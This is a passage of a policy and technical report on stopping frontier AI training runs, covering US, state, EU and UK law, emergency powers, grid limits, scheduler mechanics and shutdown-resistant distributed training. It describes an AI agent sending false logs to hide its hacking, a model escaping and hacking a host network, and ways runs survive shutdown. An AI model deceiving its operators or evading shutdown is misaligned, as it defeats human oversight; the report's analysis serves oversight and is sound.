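If the developer refused, DHS could not order the hosts to stop the training, because a company that only rents out machines for training is not a covered entity. When Amazon or Microsoft offers a developer's finished model to its own customers, however, it operates the model and sells access to it, so it could be a covered entity if the revenue was high enough. DHS could then order it to stop serving that model, but the order would not affect any training job in the same provider's buildings.

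The penalties are large, but a frontier developer could afford them for a while. A company that defies an order can be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations, but only after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The maximum fine would have taken around 16% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which averaged about $127 million a day. A developer four weeks from the end of a run could finish it and owe at most $560 million. DHS can also ask the attorney general to sue. A judge's order would be much harder to ignore than a fine, because defying it would be contempt of court.

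Another clause gives companies 30 days to fix a technical defect that caused a violation, and if they do, the violation doesn't count. This seems reasonable for paperwork and minor faults, but a company whose shutdown mechanism failed when DHS needed it might also claim the 30 days, which is almost a third of a 100-day run.

### Competing bills and their chances

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as their caucus chair from January, wants it passed before this Congress ends. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Before the midterm elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to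 Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Giella also describes AI as one of the few areas with support in both parties.

The main rival bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It covers transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and as introduced it would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on those subjects. A duty to be able to shut down a system does not clearly fall under them, so a state might still be able to impose one. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, and Lieu also wants any federal standard to be a minimum that states can exceed.

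Senate negotiators have worked on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that under this bill the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a much higher bar than in H.R. 9917, where DHS acts first and a court reviews the order later.

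Blocking a model's release and stopping its training have different effects. A developer that cannot release a model can still use it inside the company or to help train a successor. The power to block release therefore does little about dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or an escape like the one in July.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). If the ban covers building such a system, it would have to apply to training. It would be hard to decide partway through a run whether the result will be superintelligent, because even developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do when training ends. A limit on the amount of computing used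 would be easier to enforce, but it would also catch harmless models.

### California's vetoed bill and its new order

The clearest attempt to make training stoppable was California's SB 1047, two years earlier. It would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill explicitly defined this to include stopping the training, as well as every copy of the model under the developer's control.

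SB 1047 would also have required hosts, meaning anyone operating a large enough computing cluster, to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. None of the other texts here imposes a comparable duty on hosts, and it is the duty a government would most want if the developer refused to stop a run.

Even so, the duty might have missed a run spread across several sites. It applied to clusters joined by fast data center networking and capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted at the low precision that gives the highest figure. If a run had used 100,000 H100s, with 25,000 at each of four sites, no host would have reached the threshold unless the links between sites made them a single cluster. A site with 25,000 of the newest chips, which are several times faster, would reach it.

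California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop training, but it would not have let any official order a stop in an emergency. The state attorney general could have sued for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

Newsom has since moved closer to the idea. On September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order calling for recommendations on independent oversight of AI companies and on a kill switch. Five days later, his office named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as outside advisers. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), lists two proposals under consideration, which would require companies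 to let independent inspectors work inside them and to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models.

The announcement doesn't specify who could use the shutoff or whether it would cover training. An executive order directs state agencies, so a new duty on private companies would probably need legislation. If the advisers want to cover a training run on rented machines, the cluster rules in SB 1047 are the obvious starting point.

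### Europe and Britain

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it if the developer breaks its obligations or the model poses a serious risk. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's second-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $1.4 billion. The maximum daily fine in H.R. 9917 would take 70 days to reach that amount.

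The European Commission can withdraw a model only once it is on the market, and the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before then. The Commission therefore probably could not stop a company from training a model in Europe, even if it would be entitled to withdraw that model on its first day of sale.

The Commission may at least know about the run early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations in training, and developers normally know this before training starts. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of developing them, which gives the Commission grounds to ask questions during a run. A company that plans to sell in Europe has good reason to answer them.

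The Act also requires that systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, let a person interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", as Perez quotes it. Perez objects that the rule does not specify who may stop the system, when, or who is accountable if nobody does. South Korea's law also provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Both rules concern systems that are already in use.

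Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend cybersecurity regulation to data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Every site in a frontier run would be far above either threshold. The bill would also let a minister give binding directions to regulated operators when a threat to their systems puts national security at risk.

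This bill is the only one of the four texts that would let a government give an emergency order directly to a host, whose staff physically control the machines. Its weakness is the condition for giving an order, which concerns the security of the operator's own systems. A training run that is going as its developer intended does not compromise those systems. A model that had broken out of its computing job and hacked into the host's network would fit the condition much better. To stop a run that is going as intended, a minister would have to argue that the model itself was the threat, and the operator could reasonably ask which system had been attacked.

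### Why US officials could not quickly cut the power

An official who can't legally order the developer or host to stop might try to cut the electricity instead, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly and lawfully. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) attributes the legal obstacle to grid rules that don't anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or a program in one building that harms people thousands of miles away. The Energy Department has emergency powers over the grid, but their main purpose is to keep power available during shortages.

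The Brown paper illustrates the problem using a moderately dangerous AI agent. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends false logs to the company running it, so the company notices nothing. The developer of the original model has no control over the agent or the machines. The paper uses a case of this size because officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened.

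The paper lists five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power that keeps the data center going, and several kinds of legal and institutional uncertainty. It also criticizes current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. H.R. 9917 is open to this criticism because it assumes that a company ordered to act can and will do so.

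A training run is easier to find than an agent, though backup power protects both. The legal problem changes more.

According to the paper, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Court delays matter less for a half-trained model, which is of little use without another huge cluster, than for an agent that could copy itself elsewhere during the case. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, for up to 14 days at a time. If the government took two weeks to get one, a nine-month run would be about 5% further along.

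Courts have authorized unusual technical measures before. In 2011, the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The order let the government replace the operators' control servers with its own and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the malicious software.

But a judge needs a legal claim, which is harder to find against a training run. The people behind Coreflood were committing fraud, and the agent in the Brown example is breaking into hospitals, but training a large model is legal. To stop a run before it harms anyone, the government would have to show that it breaks some law or is about to cause a harm that the law recognizes, and the developer holds most of the evidence. A statute that made it illegal to continue a run after an official order would solve this problem. H.R. 9917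 comes close, but only if its definitions cover training.

### Emergency powers a president might try

A president who wanted to act without Congress would have several older laws to choose from. None was written for this purpose.

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and make companies put government contracts ahead of other customers' contracts. In principle, the government could order so much computing from the host that no machines were left for the developer. The act also shields companies from damages for complying, so the host would not have to worry about breaching its contract with the developer. This would be a strange use of a law meant to increase production, and the developer would surely challenge it. The act also lapses unless Congress renews it periodically, so it might not be in force when needed.

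The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. This power might work against Site D, where the local partner is foreign, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American developer from training at American sites. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, another power over foreign dealings, to restrict access to two Anthropic models already in use.

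A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Closing the fiber links in the four-site run would stall synchronous training, but a site could still train by itself. The wartime condition would also be hard to meet in a dispute with a domestic company.

Officials might also act first and defend the decision afterwards. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful eight weeks later, in June. If courts took as long to strike down an unlawful order to stop a 100-day training run, the run could lose more than half its schedule. Truman's commerce secretary had legal possession of the mills, but he told the companies' own executives to keep running them because the government had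 nobody else who could. A government that seized a data center would also need its staff, though turning the machines off takes less skill than making steel.

### Civil liberties and the risk of misuse

Critics worry that a government could misuse these powers. H.R. 9917 defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that pursues an unintended goal outside testing, even if it causes no harm. AI agents often do things their developers did not intend, so an administration that disliked a company could probably find a qualifying incident. It could then order a shutdown that hurt the company's customers and revenue, and the order would stay in force while the company contested it. A shutdown would also affect the speech of the many people who use these models to write and to find information.

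The bill has some safeguards against this. An order must be proportionate, DHS must report to Congress on what it ordered and why, and a federal appeals court can review the order. Supporters can also point to the June directive, in which the government forced a company to withdraw its models without a dedicated law. Lieu's office describes this as having to "awkwardly use an export law", and argues for a clear authority and process. This is a good argument for having a statute, but a weaker one for this bill's wording. Requiring the secretary to publish the reasons for an order, or a judge to confirm it within a few days, would limit abuse without slowing the first response. Outsiders might never see the evidence for a shutdown, because the bill exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from public records laws.

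A second worry is security, because criminals or a hostile state could target a mandatory shutdown mechanism. Using it at the wrong moment could also take down services that hospitals or banks depend on. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* states the most extreme version of the objection in its title. The bill partly addresses the risk of outages by directing DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

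Both risks are smaller for training. No hospital depends on an unfinished model, and developers already have software to end their own jobs, so a legal duty to keep that ability would add little for an attacker to exploit. Giving an official a direct connection to that software would be more dangerous, because anyone who stole the official's password could stop every run the connection reached. Under H.R. 9917, the order goes to the company, whose staff carry it out, so the official has no such connection.

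## How a training job is stopped at one site

Whoever orders a stop, someone has to carry it out on the machines, normally by sending a command to the job scheduler. Two schedulers common in AI clusters are Slurm, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed for supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which Google engineers created for ordinary cloud services. Both are free, and their public manuals describe almost second by second what happens to a canceled job.

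### A clean stop, step by step

A developer that wanted to stop a Slurm job cleanly would do roughly the following:

1. Save a checkpoint. Slurm can send a signal to the script that launched the job, and the script can tell the training program to save, if the developer wrote it that way.
2. Cancel the job with the command `scancel` and the job's number. Slurm accepts this only from the job's owner, the system's root user, or people whom the administrators have put in charge of the cluster or the account.
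3. Let the processes exit. Slurm wakes any sleeping processes and sends each one a termination signal, SIGTERM. A program can catch this signal and use it to write one more checkpoint.
4. Wait out the grace period. When it ends, Slurm sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch, to whatever is still running.
5. Check that Slurm has released the machines.
6. Disable the accounts and keys that could start the job again.
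7. Look for anything that would restart the job without a person.

The *scancel* manual page from SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, lists the commands and signals for stopping a job. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes a similar process for deleting a job's pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. By default, both systems give a job 30 seconds to exit before forcing it to stop.

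Thirty seconds is often too short for a final checkpoint. A training step in Meta's largest runs takes about 20 seconds. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster by the Korean scheduling-software company Lablup, found that saves took between 18 and 32 seconds. A program that finished its step before saving would often still be writing the checkpoint when it was killed. SchedMD lets administrators lengthen the grace period to about 18 hours, and Kubernetes users can also set their own. But Kubernetes sends the termination signal to different containers at different times, in no fixed order, and in synchronous training a process that exits early leaves the others waiting for its results. It is safer to save a checkpoint before cancelling the job.

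A host's staff may not be able to choose between a clean stop and a hard stop. They can send the signals if they run the scheduler, but only the developer's code can write a usable checkpoint. If that code ignores SIGTERM, the result is a hard stop even if the host follows the clean procedure exactly.

In Slurm, sending SIGKILL to a whole job kills the steps running inside it, but the job itself stays alive and keeps its machines. If the job's script runs in a loop, it can then launch the training program again on the same machines. An operator in a hurry could easily choose SIGKILL over an ordinary cancellation because it looks more forceful.

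Some processes survive even SIGKILL for a while. This usually happens when a process is waiting for network storage and can't respond to signals, according to the SchedMD support ticket *Job not ending with signals*. In the ticket's log, Slurm stopped waiting 60 seconds after the kill and took the machine out of service. Xaver (2026) reported the same problem on the Slurm users' mailing list in August, after already lengthening the grace period slightly. Checkpoints usually go to network storage, so a training job is probably most likely to have this problem while saving. A few stuck processes can't continue a synchronous run by themselves, but they delay confirmation that the site is idle.

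A Kubernetes dashboard can show an empty cluster while the chips are still working. This can happen when someone forces a deletion, because Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that its processes have ended. It can also happen when someone shuts down Kubernetes' agent on a machine, which doesn't stop the pods there. Whoever is responsible for confirming the stop should therefore check the machines as well.

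Canceling a job does not revoke anyone's access, so credentials need to be revoked separately. The developer's engineers, its automated tools and the host's administrators may each have their own way to submit work. If a retry program has its own key, it could still resubmit the job after an engineer's password is revoked.

Five companies shared the work on the cluster that Lablup studied. SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage trained the model, Lablup supplied the scheduler, VAST Data supplied the storage and Nvidia supported the hardware. When a job on 60 servers took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes, no company could find the cause from its own data, but together they found it by putting all their measurements on one timeline. Confirming a disputed stop could need the same cooperation, even at a single site.

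### Why a killed job comes back

Operators design training systems to restart a process that dies unexpectedly, on the assumption that it has failed. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, describes the usual arrangement, in which the training software monitors for crashed processes and the scheduler monitors for jobs that end abnormally. Either can isolate the fault and resume training from the latest checkpoint. They cannot reliably distinguish a hardware fault from a person killing the process on purpose.

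Slurm's default settings allow it to put a batch job back in the queue after a machine fails, so if a technician unplugs a server, the job may start again on other machines. A job that someone cancels properly doesn't return to the queue. Administrators can also make Slurm requeue jobs that end with particular error codes. Kubernetes restarts crashed containers if the pod's restart policy allows it. If another Kubernetes component manages the pods, it will normally replace any pod that someone deletes, so stopping the job means deleting that component as well.

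Over 73 days, Lablup recorded 12 chains of automatic retries by its software, with 73 attempts in total and a median gap of 11 minutes between attempts. A third of the chains succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without them. Anyone who killed this job but left the retry system running could expect another attempt in about 11 minutes.

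Many of the retries failed because too few servers were available. The scheduler starts a job only when it can allocate every server the job needs, because a partial allocation would leave processes waiting forever for others that never started. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers and the job needed 60, so the job could not start whenever more than three were unavailable. A host that withheld four servers could have kept the job in the queue, at least until the developer rewrote it to run on fewer.

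Elastic training lets a run continue after it loses some of its chips. Salpekar and colleagues tested Meta's version on about 98,000 GPUs in four nearby buildings, divided into 12 groups of 8,192. They deliberately shut down one group, and about three minutes later the other 11 were training again at full speed per chip. The software spent one of those minutes confirming that the group had failed. Most of the remaining delay came from a bug and a power-control delay that the engineers have since learned to avoid. The failed group later rejoined, which delayed the run by less than two minutes.

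Meta's design also includes a small shared service, and shutting it down with one command would probably stop the whole run. At the start of every step, the groups use the service to agree on which groups are healthy and which step comes next, and they could not agree on how to proceed without it. Only the developer could stop the run this way, because it operates the service. A host would have to take down every group in its buildings and keep the developer from getting the machines back. This is harder still if the run can survive the loss of a whole site.

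### How much work a hard stop loses

A hard stop can come at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it loses half an interval of training. Lablup's cluster normally saved every 2.23 hours, which implies an average loss of 1.1 hours, and the measured average was 0.98 hours. Unexpected failures often lost two to three hours, but operators who ended a job themselves usually did so just after a save and lost three to six minutes. Someone who can wait an hour can therefore get most of the benefit of a clean stop by ending the job just after the next checkpoint, even if the training program doesn't respond to signals.

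Saving more often reduces the loss but takes time from training. The standard compromise is Young's formula, which John Young published in 1974:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to write a checkpoint × mean time between failures)

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Ant Group's trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the interval between saves that wastes the least time. Suppose that each save takes C minutes, the interval is s minutes, and there are F failures a day. Saving then takes 1,440 × C / s minutes of the day's 1,440. Failures waste another F × s / 2 minutes, because each one loses half an interval of work on average. The total is smallest when the two amounts are equal, which gives s = √(2,880 × C / F). Since 1,440 / F is the mean time between failures in minutes, this is Young's formula. Ant Group saved Ling-1T every 48 minutes, which would be ideal if, for example,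 a save took one minute and a failure came every 19 hours.

Lablup's cluster ran for an average of 56.2 hours between failures. With a save time of 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 202,320) seconds, or about 58 minutes. At that interval, saving and lost work together would take about 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% at the cluster's actual interval of 2.23 hours. Because operators can stray this far from the best interval without losing much time, the formula is only a rough guide to how much work a hard stop would lose.

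Larger clusters fail more often. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model counted 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every 2.8 hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, 419 of these were unexpected, and hardware faults caused 78% of those. Meta later reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, which is one every 2.6 hours at eight GPUs per server. That job was twice as large as Llama 3's but failed about as often, because the rate per server had fallen by around 40%.

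Estimates of the time between failures on 100,000 GPUs vary more. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, cites evidence that this time shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. Scaling up from Meta's 32,000-GPU job on that basis gives about 50 minutes. Lablup cites an estimate of 30 minutes, and Meta's own figure is 18 minutes. The table uses Meta's figure and assumes that every save takes 30 seconds.

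| Run | Time between failures | Best interval by Young's formula | Average loss in a hard stop at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's cluster, 504 GPUs | 56 hours | 58 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 2.8 hours | 13 minutes | 6 to 7 minutes |
| Meta's recurring job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 13 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

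Young's formula doesn't apply well to the last row. *SPARe* notes that the formula works when lost work makes up most of the wasted time, but in the largest clusters the restart itself does. Its alternative formula includes restart time and suggests saving about every six minutes when a restart takes 10 minutes. *GoCkpt* (2025), which proposes a faster way to save, argues that choosing a good interval helps only up to a point, and that the main limits are the time to write a checkpoint and the time to load one.

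Meta's elastic design saves to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, even though failures are expected more often than that. It can do this because a recovering group copies the current state of the model from the memory of a healthy group, so the stored checkpoint is needed only if every group goes down. An ordinary failure therefore loses almost no work, but a hard stop that kills all the groups at once loses about 17 minutes of work on average.

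Even so, the loss is small. At the rate Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX, 17 minutes on 100,000 GPUs costs roughly $150,000. Losing 1.1 hours from a nine-month run sets it back by less than 0.02%. A power cut during a save may also make that checkpoint unusable, which would lose one more interval of training. These losses are not a good reason for a host to hesitate if it believes a run is dangerous.

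### What a sudden stop does to the power supply

The chips in a synchronous run all compute at once and then all communicate at once, so the site's power draw swings at every step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Running finished models for users doesn't cause similar swings, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

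The repetition of a training job's power swings is their most dangerous feature. Long power lines and the shafts of large generators have natural frequencies, and regular changes in power draw at the right rate can make them oscillate more and more until something breaks. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in a large training job's power draw fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to some of those frequencies. They cite an event in January 2019, when a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that ended only when the plant went offline. They put its source at about 200 megawatts and report no serious disruption, whereas *EasyRider* describes what appears to be the same event as damaging generators hundreds of miles away. Stopping a training job removes this risk because it ends the regular changes in power draw.

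A stop causes a different problem, because the power draw falls and stays down. The drop may be no larger than the one in every training step, but generators have to reduce their output to match it. Until they do, there is what NVIDIA describes as excess energy with no outlet, which other customers may notice as a change in voltage. According to *EasyRider*, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so one turbine would take between one and a half and three minutes to match the 28-megawatt drop in the paper's example.

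A large grid spreads that drop over many generators, so the effect would be very small. The Texas grid operator has warned that the simultaneous loss of 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of data center load could destabilize its system. About seventy jobs like the one in the example would have to stop at once to reach the lower figure. The newest campuses are much larger, and three one-gigawatt sites would exceed that figure if each shed 80% of its load in the same second. One site stopping alone would fall well below it, so grid stability is a reason to stagger a stop across several large sites in the same region, but a weak reason to refuse to stop one.

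The danger is greater at a site that generates its own power, such as Site B in the hypothetical run, because it has no other customers to absorb the surplus. Its turbines might shut down as a protective measure. That would also finish stopping the run, though at some risk to the equipment.

### Remedies for the swings, and how they change a stop

Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies, which also affect how a stop plays out:

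- Filler work. Microsoft's Firefly software runs pointless calculations on a chip whenever its activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5% but wasted energy. It also needs cooperation between the customer and the cloud provider, since customers usually control rented GPUs directly.
- Settings in the chip. Nvidia's GB200 systems let the operator limit how fast each chip's power may rise or fall, set a minimum power level, and keep the chip at that level for a while after its work ends. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of full power, a job used 10.5% more energy.
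- Batteries in the racks. They waste no energy, but storing enough to cover a complete shutdown would be expensive for something that happens so rarely.

One recommendation is to combine batteries with chip-level smoothing, and to use the smoothing for starting and stopping. The cloud provider can change the smoothing settings without going through the customer's software, so a host could use them before a planned stop to make the site's load fall gradually, even if the developer won't help.

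Sources disagree on how long the chips can do this. Choukse and colleagues consider the smoothing hardware's expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. In *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, Oracle estimates that the hardware will last one to two years, depending on use, and prefers software that fills the dips in power draw. Oracle was promoting its own alternative, but it also has to replace any hardware that wears out.

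*EasyRider* instead uses batteries and filters that respond directly to electrical changes, without software. This suits a hard stop because software that must first detect the drop can take up to a second to respond, and by then the load is already gone. Its 10-kilowatt prototype spread an 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a whole data center.

When the Meta engineers killed one group of GPUs in a test on a real cluster, all 98,000 GPUs stalled, and a power smoother activated to prevent an abrupt change in power draw. The stall lasted only 45 seconds and was not a permanent stop, but it suggests that killing every process at once need not shock the grid, as long as the smoothing is still running.

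Opening the main breaker is harsher, because the load disappears whatever the chips were set to do. If there is time, it is better to kill the jobs, let the power draw fall, and then switch off the racks a few rows at a time. Utilities often limit how quickly a large customer may reduce its load, and departures from planned use can bring financial penalties, which a host would probably accept in an emergency. Choukse and colleagues also want sites to have a fast monitoring system that looks for dangerous oscillations and can throttle the load or, as a last resort, disconnect circuits. A site with such a system would already have automatic equipment for a hard stop, although its purpose would be to protect the grid.

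Power smoothing also makes it harder to confirm from outside that a job has stopped. If a chip holds a minimum power level for a time after its work ends, its power readings will make it appear busy during that time. Filler software that runs separately from the training job could keep the readings high for longer. An inspector would need to know the settings before treating a high reading as evidence that the developer had ignored an order to stop.

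A software stop is unlikely to damage the chips, which already go from full power to near idle in every training step. Cutting power at a breaker is riskier because machines that have run for months sometimes fail to restart, and storage systems can lose data they were still writing.

Cooling is probably a minor concern, because the chips stop producing most of their heat as soon as they stop computing. If the pumps and fans lose power at the same moment, a little heat remains in the equipment. If the pumps and fans keep running at full speed, the room or the coolant can get too cold, but operators can correct this by turning the cooling down.

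## Experiments with training across several sites

A host that kills every process in its building and confirms that the machines are idle may halt the whole run or only slow it down, depending on the training algorithm the developer chooses.

In synchronous training across sites, each site normally holds a complete copy of the model and needs the other sites' gradients at every step to keep the copies identical. Any host can therefore halt the run, however small its share of the chips, at least until the developer's software regroups the remaining sites.

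Alternatively, each site can train on its own and exchange results only occasionally, without waiting for any sites that are missing. No single host can then halt the run. Someone would have to stop every site or shut down the software that coordinates them, and the chips may keep computing even after that software is shut down.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method for training with rare exchanges is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works as follows, according to Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*:

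1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ_old, and takes its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
3. Each site m subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, θ_old − θ_m, records how far the site has moved the model and in what direction.
4. The M sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).
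5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ_old with it.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the result and begins again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.04, which average 0.07. The simplest outer update subtracts that average, so every site restarts from 0.93, the average of the four copies. The 2023 researchers got much better models by adding momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

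Sites that exchange results every H steps send each other H times less data than if they exchanged results every step. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged results every 500 steps, and the largest model had 400 million parameters. The models were about as good as ones from ordinary training. The original DiLoCo stalls when a site disappears, because the averaging in step 4 needs every site's result. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads the traffic out by sending the model in pieces, but it also stalls when a site disappears.

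Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the wait. Each site or group of chips, called a learner, keeps training while a coordinator collects results in the background. The coordinator holds the master copy of the model and updates one of its 24 fragments at each step, so each fragment gets an update every 24 steps. It waits for a minimum number of learners to reply, which was one in most of the experiments, then gives the rest a short grace period. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text and none to those that are absent. If the fourth site in the example above dropped out, the average of the other three differences would be 0.08, the parameter would become 0.92, and training would continue.

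### Tests with chips removed on purpose

To test Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's researchers wrote a simulator that generates a schedule of failures for a very large cluster. They then trained models on roughly a thousand real chips while following the schedule. When a simulated chip failed, the training software temporarily dropped the whole block of chips around it and processed correspondingly less text.

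The schedule assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, about three times the rate implied by Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs. With 1.2 million simulated chips, one failed about every 26 seconds. Under these conditions, ordinary training did useful work 27% of the time, compared with 58% for elastic training that still synchronized at every step and 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. With four learners, at least one was training 99% of the time even at 2.4 million chips.

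The failures did little harm to the models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with eight learners and 1.2 million failing chips, averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 69.7% for the elastic synchronous version. Douillard's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), also reports that training continued after the loss of entire learners, which then rejoined.

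Two other experiments show how easily a developer could replace a lost site. In one, the researchers started with four learners and added up to twelve more partway through. With sixteen learners available for half of the computing work, training took 62% of the original time. That is about the best possible result, because doing half the work at normal speed and half at four times that speed would take 62.5%. In the other, they mixed two generations of Google's chips that differed in speed by 18% and slowed some learners further. The model was about as good as one trained with every learner waiting for the slowest. This depended on the grace period, without which the average vision score fell from about 37% to 26%.

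The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The links between them carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from their existing internet connections. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data center, while ordinary synchronous training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call the comparison with synchronous training "somewhat contrived", because nobody would attempt a large synchronous run without first arranging faster links.

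### Training over the internet

Prime Intellect, a startup, went further in late 2024 and trained a model on machines from about thirty contributors, who joined and left during the run. The model, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. At its peak, the run used 112 GPUs in 14 servers across three continents. The GPUs spent 83% of their time computing when the servers were on different continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

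The closest public precedent for a run that spans several hosts and countries kept going when hosts withdrew. Its machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what these methods mean for governments. If a contributor's server fails in such a network, the others can reorganize, and a replacement can get what it needs from them.

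INTELLECT-1 was also small. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training it took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^25 at which a developer must notify the European Commission. Models trained this way also did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues point out that their makers were mainly trying to show that such training was possible.

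### How far the small runs carry over

Bandwidth probably would not stop the method from working on a model with 2 trillion parameters, about 170 times as large as the one Google trained across the country. Each site would have to exchange about 83 billion parameters per step, a twenty-fourth of the total. At 16 bits per parameter and five seconds per step, that is roughly 270 gigabits per second for each site, before overhead. Training the same model synchronously would take about 170 terabits per second, or 600 times as much. Compressing the results to four bits would cut the traffic further, and did almost no damage in a test on a 2-billion-parameter model.

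Model quality is harder to extrapolate, but there is some reason for optimism. Douillard and colleagues found that Decoupled DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as runs get bigger, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found the same for DiLoCo. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens scored 54.4% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 55.1% with ordinary training. With 50 times as many tokens, it scored 64.9% and 64.5%, respectively.

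But gaps this small could be noise, and the benchmarks are mostly simple tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense. After further training to make the 5-billion-parameter models more useful, the DiLoCo version did much better than the ordinary one at math (35.4% against 23.8%) and somewhat worse on general knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%). A frontier developer would want much better evidence before risking billions of dollars on the method.

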